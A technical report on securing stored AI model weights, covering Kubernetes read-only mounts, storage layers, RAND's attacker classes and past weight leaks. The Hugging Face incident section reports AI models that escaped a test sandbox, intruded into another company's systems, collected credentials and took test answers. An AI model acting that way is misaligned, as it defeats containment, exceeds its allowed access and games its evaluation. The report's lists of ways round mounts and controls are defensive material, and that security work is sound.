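# Protecting stored AI model weights: read-only serving, access control and theft risk

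## Model weights, weight stores and what happens in a cold start

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produced. A working model consists of the weights and the code that runs them, which computes an answer to a prompt by multiplying and adding with the weights. For a large language model, the weights fill files of several hundred gigabytes or more. The developer has to store those files, send them to the machines that answer requests, and load them into the memory of accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) before the model can answer.

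Protecting stored weights along that route means preserving their integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody changes the weights without authorization. If someone does, customers may be using a model that its developer never tested. Confidentiality means that nobody reads or copies the weights without authorization. Exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of weights from the systems where their owner keeps them, breaks confidentiality but leaves the original files unchanged. A safeguard for integrity may therefore do nothing to prevent theft, and read-only storage is the standard example.

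### What a weight file contains

A model groups its weights into tensors, which are grids of numbers, one or more for each part of each layer. Safetensors is a common file format for them. According to the library's documentation on docs.rs, a Safetensors file opens with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the raw numbers follow. The file holds no executable content, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, so loading it cannot run code on the machine, which was a known danger of the older pickle format. This removes one way to attack a serving machine, but it doesn't protect against altered weights, because a file with changed numbers is still a valid Safetensors file.

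The weights usually come with a few small files, including a configuration file that describes the architecture (how many layers, of what kind and width) and tokenizer files that turn text into numbers. Engineers call the whole set a checkpoint. Its size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model with 1.8 billion weights at two bytes each, which comes to about 3.6 GB.

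Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training. RAND (2024), an American research organization, lists only two other things they need: computing power for inference (producing answers) and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (pieces of words). Those prices are old, but the gap is so wide that even large price changes would not close it. The hardware is also obtainable. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, onto the four GPUs of a single machine. A thief running a copy on such a machine would also avoid the developer's monitoring and usage limits.

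### One cold start, step by step

A cold start is everything that happens between the decision to start a new model server and the server's first answer. Cold starts are routine. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) lists four occasions for one: a provider loads a rarely used model on demand, a burst of requests calls for more servers, a developer changes the weights or the configuration, or a crashed server has to be restarted. An operator therefore cannot cut off access to the weights after the first deployment. The serving nodes (the machines with accelerators) must be able to load them from the weight store (the storage system that holds the published files) at any hour, usually with nobody watching.

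A container is a program packaged with the libraries it needs and isolated from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, starts containers in pods. A pod is one or more containers that start together on one machine. A volume is storage that a pod can use, and a mount makes the volume appear as a directory inside a container. Manning's *Adding volumes for storage, configuration, and metadata* notes that a volume can be mounted for reading and writing or for reading only. Object storage keeps whole files under names and sends them over the network on request. Google Cloud describes it as a common place to keep checkpoints long term.

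**Scheduling.** Kubernetes holds a description of each pod, including its volumes. A scheduler picks a machine with free accelerators, and an agent on that machine, the kubelet, starts the pod. According to TechTarget's *Kubernetes volume*, the kubelet can also report a volume it cannot safely use, and Kubernetes then looks for another arrangement. At this stage the weights are still only in the store. The store's operator may well encrypt the disks, but if the store decrypts files on request, every caller with read permission gets plaintext. The store's administrators and the people who publish models can change the files. Anyone who can edit the pod's description can change which files the server will load.

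The new server has to authenticate to show that it is allowed to read the weights. In a worked example from the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, the operator creates an access token with read permission on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and stores it as a Kubernetes secret, which is meant for passwords and keys. The container receives the token when it starts. The weights have not been transferred yet, but any program in the container can now use the token to download them. Because the token grants only read permission, the program can't use it to publish a changed version.

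**Transfer or mounting.** The server can either download the weights or mount a volume that already holds them. In the CNCF example, the server downloads the files on its first start to a volume it can write to, and later restarts reuse that copy. The pod then has its own full plaintext copy, and the serving program has permission to alter the files that the next start will rely on. With a mounted volume, the bytes cross the network only as the program reads them. Red Hat, a software company, describes a deployment at a manufacturer in which every GPU node mounts one shared volume and keeps no copy on its own disk. In either design, the weights cross the network in plaintext unless the operator encrypts the connection, and someone who controls the network path could record or tamper with them.

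**Reading into host memory.** Host memory is the machine's ordinary working memory, separate from the memory on its accelerators. Kabakibo and colleagues describe how the loader for Safetensors files maps the file into host memory and then copies it to the accelerator. The operating system keeps the data it has read in a page cache, in plaintext, in case a program needs it again. The cache can hold enough of a model to make the next start much faster. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that, with an empty cache, a 16.38 GB model took 201 seconds to start from a shared file system and 138 seconds from local storage. With the model already cached, it took about 11 seconds from either. An administrator of the machine, or an intruder with the same rights, can read that memory. Some loaders skip this step and send data straight from storage to the accelerator.

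**Copying to accelerator memory.** The weights are then copied over the bus from the host to the accelerators' own memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that in most deployments today this transfer is unencrypted, and that the weights stay in accelerator memory as plaintext for as long as the server runs. The paper assumes a developer who rents machines and controls the virtual machine, the drivers and the serving software, but not the physical hardware, the bus or the neighbouring tenants. It counts all three of these as places from which an attacker might read the weights. An intruder inside the serving software can also read them, and can change the loaded copy. That change disappears when the server stops, and it does not reach the store unless the intruder can also write there.

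Once the weights are loaded, the server still has to compile the model for its hardware, measure how much memory is left for requests and do a few warm-up runs before it answers its first request. Red Hat notes that vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, does not access the stored files again for the rest of the session. In principle, an operator could therefore withdraw a node's access to the store as soon as loading is over and restore it for the next start.

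Published measurements seem to disagree about how much of a cold start is spent moving weights. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 5–11% for models of 1 to 14 billion weights. In one 74-second start, loading took 6.9 seconds and compilation took 24.4. Verma, by contrast, found that loading took far longer than anything else. Storage speed probably explains most of the difference, since Kim and colleagues read from a fast local disk, whereas Verma's local storage delivered 130 MB/s. Model size also matters, because Kabakibo and colleagues found that loading time grows in direct proportion to it, while most of the other work does not. For a frontier model on shared storage, loading should be treated as a large part of the wait, and any security check that reads every byte again will add to it.

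### The example model

All the arithmetic from here on uses a hypothetical model with one trillion weights of one byte each. It takes up 1 TB, and 50 serving nodes each hold a complete copy. Real models fall on either side of this size. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro checkpoint that Zhu and colleagues used takes up 805 GB, at about half a byte per weight, and they mention a newer model, Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion weights.

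| Reading speed per node | Time to read 1 TB | Demand if 50 nodes start together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 GB/s (a one-gigabit line) | 2 hours 13 minutes | 6.25 GB/s |
| 1 GB/s | about 17 minutes | 50 GB/s |
| 10 GB/s | 100 seconds | 500 GB/s |

These times are lower bounds, and actual loading can take much longer. Zhu and colleagues found that existing software took 45 to 67 seconds to load DeepSeek-V4-Pro even when it was already in host memory, although the bus could have carried each GPU's share in 1.2 seconds. The software was slow because it handled tens of thousands of separate tensors one at a time.

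The right-hand column shapes the storage design. Suppose the store can deliver 10 GB/s in total. One node starting alone can continue its startup after 100 seconds. Fifty nodes starting together get 0.2 GB/s each and wait 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes. Zhu and colleagues saw bandwidth divided in the same way when they copied weights from one GPU to others. A single reader received 825 GB/s, and eight readers received about 104 GB/s each.

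Operators have two solutions, which they often combine. The first is to buy a shared volume built for many readers, such as Google Cloud's Hyperdisk ML, which many machines can attach in read-only mode. It delivers up to 2 TiB/s, more than four times what the 50 nodes need. Google Cloud's *Accelerate AI/ML data loading with Hyperdisk ML* cites 2,500 nodes at a combined 1.2 TiB/s. If all 2,500 read at once, each gets about half a gigabyte per second, and the example model takes about 32 minutes to transfer. The second solution is to keep copies closer to the accelerators, either in a cache within the same data centre zone, for which Google Cloud quotes up to 2.5 TB/s, or on each node's own disk. These speeds are the vendor's maximums, and an operator should expect less.

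The choice between a shared volume and local caches also affects security. A shared volume leaves only one set of files to guard, but if someone alters those files, all 50 nodes load the altered version at their next start. Local caches limit the damage from an alteration on one node to that node, but they add 50 copies of the weights, and a thief could steal the weights from any of them.

### What a read-only mount protects

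Inference uses a model's weights for each answer without modifying them, as Jain and colleagues note, and a developer who improves a model publishes new files instead of editing the old ones on a serving node. A serving node does write other files. For example, vLLM saves its compiled code to disk, which took up 34 MB for one model of 7 billion weights in measurements by Kim and colleagues. Those files can go to a separate writable volume. Read-only access is harder to enforce when each server downloads its own copy of the weights, because something on the node must be able to write them at least once.

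A read-only mount makes the operating system enforce this. Programs in the container can read the weight files, but any attempt to change, delete or replace them through that mount fails. This protects against accidents, such as a faulty script overwriting a checkpoint, and against an intruder who has taken over the serving program but not the underlying machine. The benefit is large for a shared volume, because one compromised server can't use its mount to tamper with the weights that the other 49 will load. Removing write permission has almost no downside, since serving doesn't need it.

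However, a read-only mount only blocks writes made through that mount, and there may be other ways to change the files. Someone using a publisher's stolen password, a second machine that mounts the same volume for writing, or an administrator of the storage system can change the weights while every serving node still has them mounted read-only. An intruder with full control of a node may be able to remount the volume as writable, if the store permits it. A mount marked read-only may also contain writable mounts beneath it (Kubernetes, 2024). If someone altered the weights before publication, the nodes will load the altered version even though the mount is read-only.

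A read-only mount does not prevent copying. The server has to read the whole file to work, and a program that can read a file can send it somewhere else. With the example model, an intruder inside one serving container can read the same 1 TB whether or not the mount is read-only.

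## Who might steal or alter weights, and what past cases show

How much that matters depends on who is likely to get into the container or any other place the weights pass through. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) is a common starting point. It covers the theft, copying and imitation of frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. It calls integrity important but leaves it out of scope. A developer can therefore learn from its ratings how hard the weights are to steal, but very little about how hard they are to alter.

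### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND divides attackers into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5, according to their skill, money, time and existing access. Each security level (SL) should withstand the class with the same number, so a system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker.

| Class | Level that should stop it | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation |
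|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | SL1 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less than this but already has access |
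| OC4 | SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their ordinary work | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
| OC5 | SL5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal groups because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. RAND still uses this scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions unchanged.

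RAND describes a benchmark system for each level, and each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it. SL1 mostly requires using standard products properly, with multifactor authentication and a log of who accessed what. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them in transit, holds the encryption keys in a key management system and tracks copies. At SL3, authorized people can work with the weights only through software interfaces that make copying difficult, and two independent layers of security are required. SL4 isolates the weight storage, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it and, where available, uses confidential computing (hardware isolation meant to keep the machine's operator from reading data in use). SL5 adds more advanced forms of network isolation. In 2024, RAND thought nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from an OC5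 attacker, and that the missing measures might take around five years to develop and deploy.

These benchmarks are suggestions, not a standard, and RAND takes no position on which models should have which level. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer therefore can't cite an SL2 rating as evidence that its weights are safe from its own storage administrators.

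RAND also named eight urgent priorities, without ranking them against each other:

- a security plan aimed specifically at the theft of weights
- a small number of monitored systems to hold all copies
- fewer people with access
- interfaces that resist copying
- a programme against insider threats
- several layers of defence
- testing by outside experts who imitate real attackers
- confidential computing

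According to the report, most of these are feasible within about a year, and confidential computing is the hardest, but RAND's accompanying press release described every measure it listed as feasible in that time. Keeping copies in only a few places is difficult for anyone serving a model at scale. In the running example, 50 nodes hold the weights in accelerator memory at once, whichever storage design the operator chooses. Read-only mounts are not among the eight priorities, which makes sense because the list is about theft.

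### Where the feasibility figures come from

An attack vector is one technique that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing that system, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence (such as bribery and extortion). RAND included most of them because it found evidence that someone had used them successfully against a real system. It also included a technique if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several of them said they knew of real cases that were not public.

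The experts were 32 interviewees, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They estimated the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed with each technique. RAND showed them draft scores, revised the scores based on their comments and held workshops to debate the results. The final scores run from 1, meaning a chance of up to 20%, to 5, meaning more than 80%, in steps of 20 percentage points.

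Two of the techniques are especially relevant to a weight store. The first is using exposed credentials, such as a leaked password or access token. RAND estimates that this has a 40–60% chance of success for an amateur and more than 80% for a top-priority state operation. The second is finding an additional, less secure copy of the data. RAND estimates the chance of success at 20–40% for an amateur, 40–60% for a criminal group, and more than 80% for both classes of state operation. The local caches described earlier are such copies if the operator guards them less carefully than the store.

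These percentages are expert judgements, not measured success rates. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about what states can do, especially through side channels (information that leaks from hardware through its power use, emissions and so on). Most agreed that nobody really knew how likely AI-specific attacks were to succeed.

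RAND's percentages assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, and they count an attack as successful if it contributes directly to stealing the weights, even if several further steps remain. They therefore don't mean that an amateur with a leaked password has an even chance of stealing a frontier model. Suppose that a theft takes three independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. One attempt would succeed 12.5% of the time, but ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 74% of the time. This is why a state that can run 100 operations a year is so difficult to defend against. Real steps and attempts are not independent, so neither number is an estimate of actual risk.

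RAND used the scores to decide which protections belong at which security level, generally introducing a protection at the lowest level where the matching attacker scores above 1. For example, side-channel attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so protection against the simplest attacks using leaked emissions first appears in the SL4 benchmark. By this measure, nine of the 38 techniques in RAND's table are out of reach for everyone below OC4, including armed break-ins and getting an agent hired by the developer, although the report's text counts eight. A company that worries only about criminals can reasonably leave these techniques out of its plans.

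### Attackers at each stage of a cold start

RAND's classes group attackers by their resources, but whether a read-only mount helps depends on where in the cold start an attacker gets in. The mount doesn't stop any of the attackers below from copying the weights, so the last column covers only alteration.

| Attacker | What they can reach | Does a read-only mount stop them from altering the weights? |
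|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen credential | The store itself, at the step where a new server authenticates | No. The credential's own permissions decide. A serving node's read-only token can't change the files, but a publisher's credential can |
| Compromised serving process | The mounted files and the copies in memory | Yes for the stored files, no for the copy already loaded |
| Storage administrator | The stored files, and the rules about who may change them | No. The administrator doesn't go through the node's mount |
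| Cloud operator | The host machine and its memory, and often the storage service too | No. The operator controls the layer beneath the system that enforces the mount |
| Person with physical access | Disks, cables and the connections between chips | No. The mount has no effect on a disk that someone has removed |
| State service | Potentially all of the above | Only if it comes in through the serving process |

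A read-only mount therefore defends well against an attacker in one of the six positions. Attackers are likely to reach that position because the serving process is the part that takes input from strangers. RAND estimates that an amateur has at most a 20% chance of finding and using an existing flaw in the machine-learning software, compared with 60–80% for a criminal group and more than 80% for an OC5 operation. An attacker who breaks into the serving process can't change the stored files through a read-only mount and has to look for another way.

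Attackers can also bribe insiders. RAND gives a criminal group a 60–80% chance of getting help from someone inside an average technology company, the same as its estimate for exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. If the same group could either break into a serving node or bribe a storage administrator, hardening only the node may lead it to choose bribery. The developer also has to limit what one administrator can do without a second person's approval.

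Using a cloud provider reduces some risks and adds others. RAND notes that organizations gain various protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and a small company's provider probably has much better security staff than the company does. But the provider's administrators, and anyone who compromises them, have access beneath the developer's own controls. For attacks through vendors with access to information in general, RAND estimates a 20–40% chance of success for OC3 and 60–80% for OC5. Relying on the provider makes sense against amateurs, but a developer worried about states needs some way to keep the provider from reading the weights.

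RAND estimates that OC3 and OC4 attackers each have a 40–60% chance of getting direct physical access to sensitive systems. Their chance of defeating tamper-resistant hardware is lower, at no more than 20% for OC3 and 20–40% for OC4. This difference is a reason to encrypt the disks and keep the keys in tamper-resistant hardware.

A state service can combine these positions and pick the weakest. It can also reuse tools and access it has already paid for, so the price of a single attack is a poor guide to whether a state would attempt it. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that protection is considerably harder for a developer in a country whose own intelligence services carry out operations at home.

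An AI model that acts against its operator is best treated as a kind of insider, because it starts with the access the operator gave it.

### What past cases involved

News reports use "theft" for several different losses, and protecting the weight store prevents only some of them. Someone who steals the weights has a working model, while someone who steals trade secrets, such as chip designs or training methods, still has to build something with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, though a thief without these could sell it to someone who has them. The two losses can overlap, because the weights may reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

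Someone with a stolen account can use a model without authorization while its weights stay where they are. An attacker can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model on the original's answers, and in model extraction, the attacker tries to work out the weights from those answers. RAND includes both in its 38 techniques but considers them hard, with a 40–60% chance of success even for OC5, its most capable category of attacker. Read-only mounts, file permissions and disk encryption don't prevent either, because the attacker never touches the files.

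**Leaked weights.** By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports on Meta's LLaMA and on a model from Mistral, a French developer. In February 2023, Meta offered the LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a public download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face that turned out to be Mistral's. The company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

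In both cases, the developer had already allowed the weights to leave its systems, so nobody had to break into a weight store, and stronger storage security at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented either leak. Controls on the recipients failed. Confidentiality is also harder to restore than integrity, because a developer can replace an altered file with a good copy, but neither company could recall the copies that strangers had downloaded.

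In March 2024, the US Department of Justice charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Prosecutors said that he had copied hundreds of confidential files to a personal cloud account while working there and had secretly been involved with Chinese technology companies. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. The case concerned designs and documents rather than model weights, but it is relevant to a weight store because Ding was an employee with legitimate access to the files. Documents are far smaller than weights, however, so copying them produces much less traffic for a monitoring system to detect.

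**The Hugging Face intrusion.** On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had entered part of the model library's production infrastructure. A malicious dataset made one of the company's data-processing machines run the intruder's code. The intruder then took over the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services.

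Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's production database. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident mainly to a research model used only internally. By then, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it.

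After the intrusion, Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. It also said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. That is a stronger claim, because verification means that someone checked the files, while finding no evidence of tampering may only mean that nothing suspicious appeared in the logs. The disclosure doesn't specify whether any of the exposed credentials could have been used to change a hosted model, and the company was still investigating whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data. Alteration looks unlikely on the published evidence, partly because the intruding models were apparently looking for test answers. A user who needs certainty would have to compare the downloaded files with a record from the model's original publisher.

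The incident also makes some of RAND's scores look out of date. In 2024, RAND gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of finding and using a previously unknown flaw, and lone professionals 20–40%. OpenAI's models found and used such flaws more than once in a single operation. They had a lot of computing power and lacked the safeguards of a public product, so not every hobbyist can necessarily do the same. But skills that used to require a team may soon be available to a small group with a capable enough model. RAND had marked social engineering, password cracking and all the AI-specific techniques as liable to change very rapidly, but not the discovery of unknown flaws.

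In 2025, TIME reported on a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote the study, said they had learned from conversations with national security officials and data centre operators that someone had attacked a top US technology company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property. TIME doesn't name the company or the attacker, specify whether weights were stolen, or cite any source for the claim besides the Harrises. The claim may well be true, but it can't count as a documented theft of weights.

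The same study cited a former OpenAI researcher who described two weaknesses that could let a state steal weights. One had reportedly gone unfixed for months after someone raised it on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to, and that they seemed outdated and did not reflect its current practices. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the details were withheld.

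None of these cases involves a confirmed alteration of model weights. The nearest precedent that RAND cites involves ordinary software. *Wired* reported in 2010 that the hackers who broke into Google had been able to alter source code. The case shows that intruders can gain write access to a major company's central files, which is the kind of access an attacker would need to tamper with published weights.

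### What the record can reveal about frequency

The public record shows that weights do leak, that people with legitimate access are a real source of loss, and that an intruder can gain deep access to a company that stores other people's models. It isn't enough to estimate how often anyone steals weights from a developer's own store.

One reason is that the known cases became public in unrepresentative ways. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks were discovered because someone posted the weights for anyone to download. A competitor or a state that wanted to use stolen weights would keep the theft secret, and since copying leaves the originals unchanged, the developer might never notice. RAND cites earlier research that most advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they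 knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that testimony, and people who work on secret attacks may overestimate how common they are, but the public list is very unlikely to be complete.

There are also too few companies holding frontier weights for a clean record to prove much. Suppose ten developers had each guarded such weights for three years with no known thefts. Even if every theft became public, that record would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an annual risk of nearly 10% for each developer. If only a quarter of thefts became public, that figure would rise to about 38%. The true rate could also be close to zero. A developer deciding how much protection to buy therefore has to rely mainly on what attackers can do and how much they would gain.

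## Making the weight store read-only for serving nodes

The operator can deny a serving process write access at any layer between the program and the disk. Enforcing this in the storage service is much safer than enforcing it on the serving node, because an intruder who takes over the node can switch off restrictions enforced there but would have to break into another system to get past the storage service's.

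### Six layers that can refuse a write

The table lists the layers roughly from weakest to strongest. NFS, the Network File System, is a common protocol for sharing directories over a network. A server "exports" a directory by making it available to other machines.

| Layer | Who enforces it | What it covers | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container mount | The node's operating system | One container | Anyone who can edit the pod's description, or a privileged container |
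| Volume claim, as the pod uses it | Kubernetes and the node's operating system | Every container in the pod | Anyone who can create or edit pods |
| Node mount | The node's operating system | Every pod on the node that uses that mount | An administrator of the node |
| Storage export or disk attachment | The NFS server or the cloud's disk service | The whole node, including its administrator | An administrator of the server or the cloud account |
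| Object-store permission | The storage service, on each request | Anyone using the node's identity, from any machine | Anyone who can change permissions in the store |
| Write-once retention | The storage service, until a set date | Everyone, including publishers | In its strict form, nobody in the customer's organization |

The fourth layer brings the biggest improvement because it moves enforcement off the node. An NFS server that exports a directory read-only rejects writes to it however the node has mounted it. An operator with time for only one layer should choose one that the storage side enforces. The container mount is still worth adding because it takes only one line of configuration.

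The ranking is only a rule of thumb, because some products are stricter than their category. For example, once an operator has shared a Hyperdisk ML volume in read-only mode, Google Cloud offers no way to make it writable again. An administrator can delete the disk or point the nodes at another one, but can't edit its files. An ordinary object-store permission is weaker in this respect, because an administrator can change it in seconds.

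Object-store permissions depend on the identity making the request, not on how the bucket (a named collection of files in object storage) is mounted. If a node mounts a bucket read-only but its identity has write permission, any program that can use that identity can bypass the mount and replace the files through the store's interface.

With write-once retention, the storage service blocks everyone, including the publisher, from changing or deleting a file until a date the publisher set. Cloud stores commonly offer a lenient form, which selected administrators can lift, and a strict form, which they can't shorten. Under the strict form, a developer has to keep paying for a mistaken 1 TB upload until the date passes, and can't destroy a model's weights before then. In stores that keep several versions under one name, the lock may protect only the existing version. Someone can then upload a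 new version under the same name, and a node that requests the file by name alone will get the new one.

### How Kubernetes treats read-only volumes

Kubernetes keeps two records for storage that outlives a pod. A PersistentVolume describes a piece of storage, such as a disk or an NFS share, and a PersistentVolumeClaim is a request for one. The pod's description names a claim, and Kubernetes mounts the volume matched to that claim.

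Both records list access modes. ReadWriteOnce means that one node can mount the volume for reading and writing, ReadOnlyMany that many nodes can mount it for reading, and ReadWriteMany that many nodes can mount it for both. According to Kubernetes' *Volumes*, no access mode stops writes once the volume is mounted, not even ReadOnlyMany, despite its name. Kubernetes uses access modes to match claims with volumes, and sometimes to limit which nodes can mount a volume.

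Hogan (2020), in *Read-Only Persistent Volumes on vSAN File Services*, tested this on a VMware file share. He requested the share as ReadOnlyMany and gave it to two pods, but the claim did not stop pods from writing. A separate setting, `readOnly: true`, in each pod's own reference to the claim determined whether that pod could write. Hogan found it odd that the pod controls this rather than the claim. It is also a security weakness, because whoever writes the pod's description controls its write access.

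The operator can narrow that gap with an admission policy, a rule that Kubernetes checks before it accepts a new pod. The v1.34 edition of Kubernetes' *Volumes* gives a one-line rule that rejects pods with an outdated volume type, and a similar rule could reject any pod that mounts the weights without `readOnly: true`.

Three settings share the name `readOnly`, and each covers a different amount:

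- On a container's volume mount, it stops that container from writing. Another container in the same pod can still mount the volume for writing.
- On the pod's reference to the claim, it covers every container in the pod.
- In the `csi` part of a PersistentVolume, it makes Kubernetes ask the storage driver to attach the volume read-only. (CSI, the Container Storage Interface, is the standard way for storage vendors to plug their products into Kubernetes.) The default is false, and the effect depends on the driver.

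Even the third setting applies only to the PersistentVolume, which is a record describing the storage, and doesn't lock the storage itself. A second PersistentVolume can describe the same disk or share without the setting. This can easily happen by accident, because claims work only within one namespace (a partition of a cluster). The publishing jobs should probably run in a different namespace from the servers, and they then need their own PersistentVolume for the shared storage, which will be writable.

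A read-only mount can contain another mount that is still writable. Kubernetes' *KEP-3857*, the design proposal for a fix, gives the example of a USB drive that stays writable at `/mnt/usbstorage` although `/mnt` is read-only. A single disk of weights has nothing mounted inside it, so the problem mainly affects pods that use a directory of the node itself, where an administrator may have mounted an NFS share of models.

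A second field, `recursiveReadOnly`, fixes this, but it works only alongside `readOnly: true`, according to the Kubernetes documentation. It has been stable since v1.33. With the value `Enabled`, the pod fails to start unless the node has Linux 5.12 or later and a container runtime that supports the feature, such as containerd 2.0 or CRI-O 1.30. With `IfPossible`, Kubernetes falls back to an ordinary read-only mount on nodes without that support. `Enabled` is the better choice for weights, because a failed start gets noticed. Kubernetes also records in the pod's status which kind of mount it used.

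**Read-only root file systems.** The setting `readOnlyRootFilesystem` makes the container's own files read-only, including the serving program, as described in Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container*. It doesn't affect volumes, so a container with a read-only root can still overwrite weights stored on a writable volume. The setting makes it harder for an intruder to plant altered code, but the benefit is modest because Kubernetes already discards changes to the container's own files when it restarts. According to the same guide, a container always keeps the ability to gain privileges if it runs as privileged or has the Linux capability CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Such a container may be able to remount the weights as writable.

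**Image volumes.** Kubernetes can also mount the contents of a container image as a volume, which is always read-only. It introduced the feature in v1.31, and according to Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod*, it has been stable and on by default since v1.36. The container runtime usually also stops programs on the volume from running, which is harmless if the volume holds only weights. Kubernetes v1.37 added an option to do the same for other volume types, but it is experimental and off by default.

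### A configuration for the example model

These two excerpts put the example model on a shared Hyperdisk ML volume. They leave out the PersistentVolumeClaim, the accelerator settings and the rules that keep pods in the disk's zone. The capacity is 1,100 GiB because 1 TB is about 931 GiB and the file system needs some space.

```yaml
# PersistentVolume (excerpt)
spec:
  capacity:
    storage: 1100Gi
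  accessModes: [ReadOnlyMany]            # for matching; blocks no writes
  persistentVolumeReclaimPolicy: Retain  # deleting the claim keeps the disk
  csi:
    driver: pd.csi.storage.gke.io
    volumeHandle: projects/PROJECT/zones/ZONE/disks/example-model-v7
    fsType: ext4
    readOnly: true                       # attach the disk read-only
---
# Pod template for the 50 servers (excerpt)
spec:
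  containers:
  - name: server
    securityContext:
      privileged: false
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true       # protects the program's own files
    volumeMounts:
    - name: weights
      mountPath: /models
      readOnly: true                     # this container can't write
      recursiveReadOnly: Enabled         # nor write to mounts beneath
    - name: scratch
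      mountPath: /scratch                # compiled code, temporary files
  volumes:
  - name: weights
    persistentVolumeClaim:
      claimName: example-model-v7        # the pointer to one version
      readOnly: true                     # no container in the pod can write
  - name: scratch
    emptyDir:
      sizeLimit: 20Gi
```

The `Retain` line keeps the underlying disk when its claim is deleted. For volumes that Kubernetes creates on demand, the default policy deletes the disk along with the claim, so someone with permission to delete the claim could destroy the published weights despite the read-only settings above. Kubernetes waits until no pod is using the claim before deleting it.

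An `emptyDir` is an empty directory that Kubernetes creates for a pod and deletes when the pod is removed. KubeDojo's tutorial *Module 4.4* recommends one for temporary files because many programs fail when their root file system is read-only.

### Four ways to deliver the weights

| Design | Speed for the example model | What refuses a write | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network file system | 83 minutes for 50 nodes if the server delivers 10 GB/s in total | The server's export rule | An overloaded or broken server delays every start |
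| Shared read-only disk | As little as 95 seconds for 50 nodes, if the operator buys enough throughput | The cloud's disk service | The disk serves one zone, and copies in other zones may differ |
| Object storage, mounted or streamed | Depends on the network, the cache and the loader | The permissions of the node's identity | Someone replaces a file under the same name |
| Container image | About 17 minutes for a first download at 1 GB/s per node, plus unpacking; later starts read the local disk | The container runtime, and the registry's permissions | A failed download blocks the start, or a tag points to new contents |

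**Network file system.** NFS suits a developer with its own data centre, and most software can use it without changes, but it allows many machines to write at once. A pod can request a read-only NFS mount, but only the server's export rule can stop the node's administrator from writing. The publisher must be able to write to the same files, so the server needs a separate rule for the publishing machine. An error in that rule could give all 50 nodes write access.

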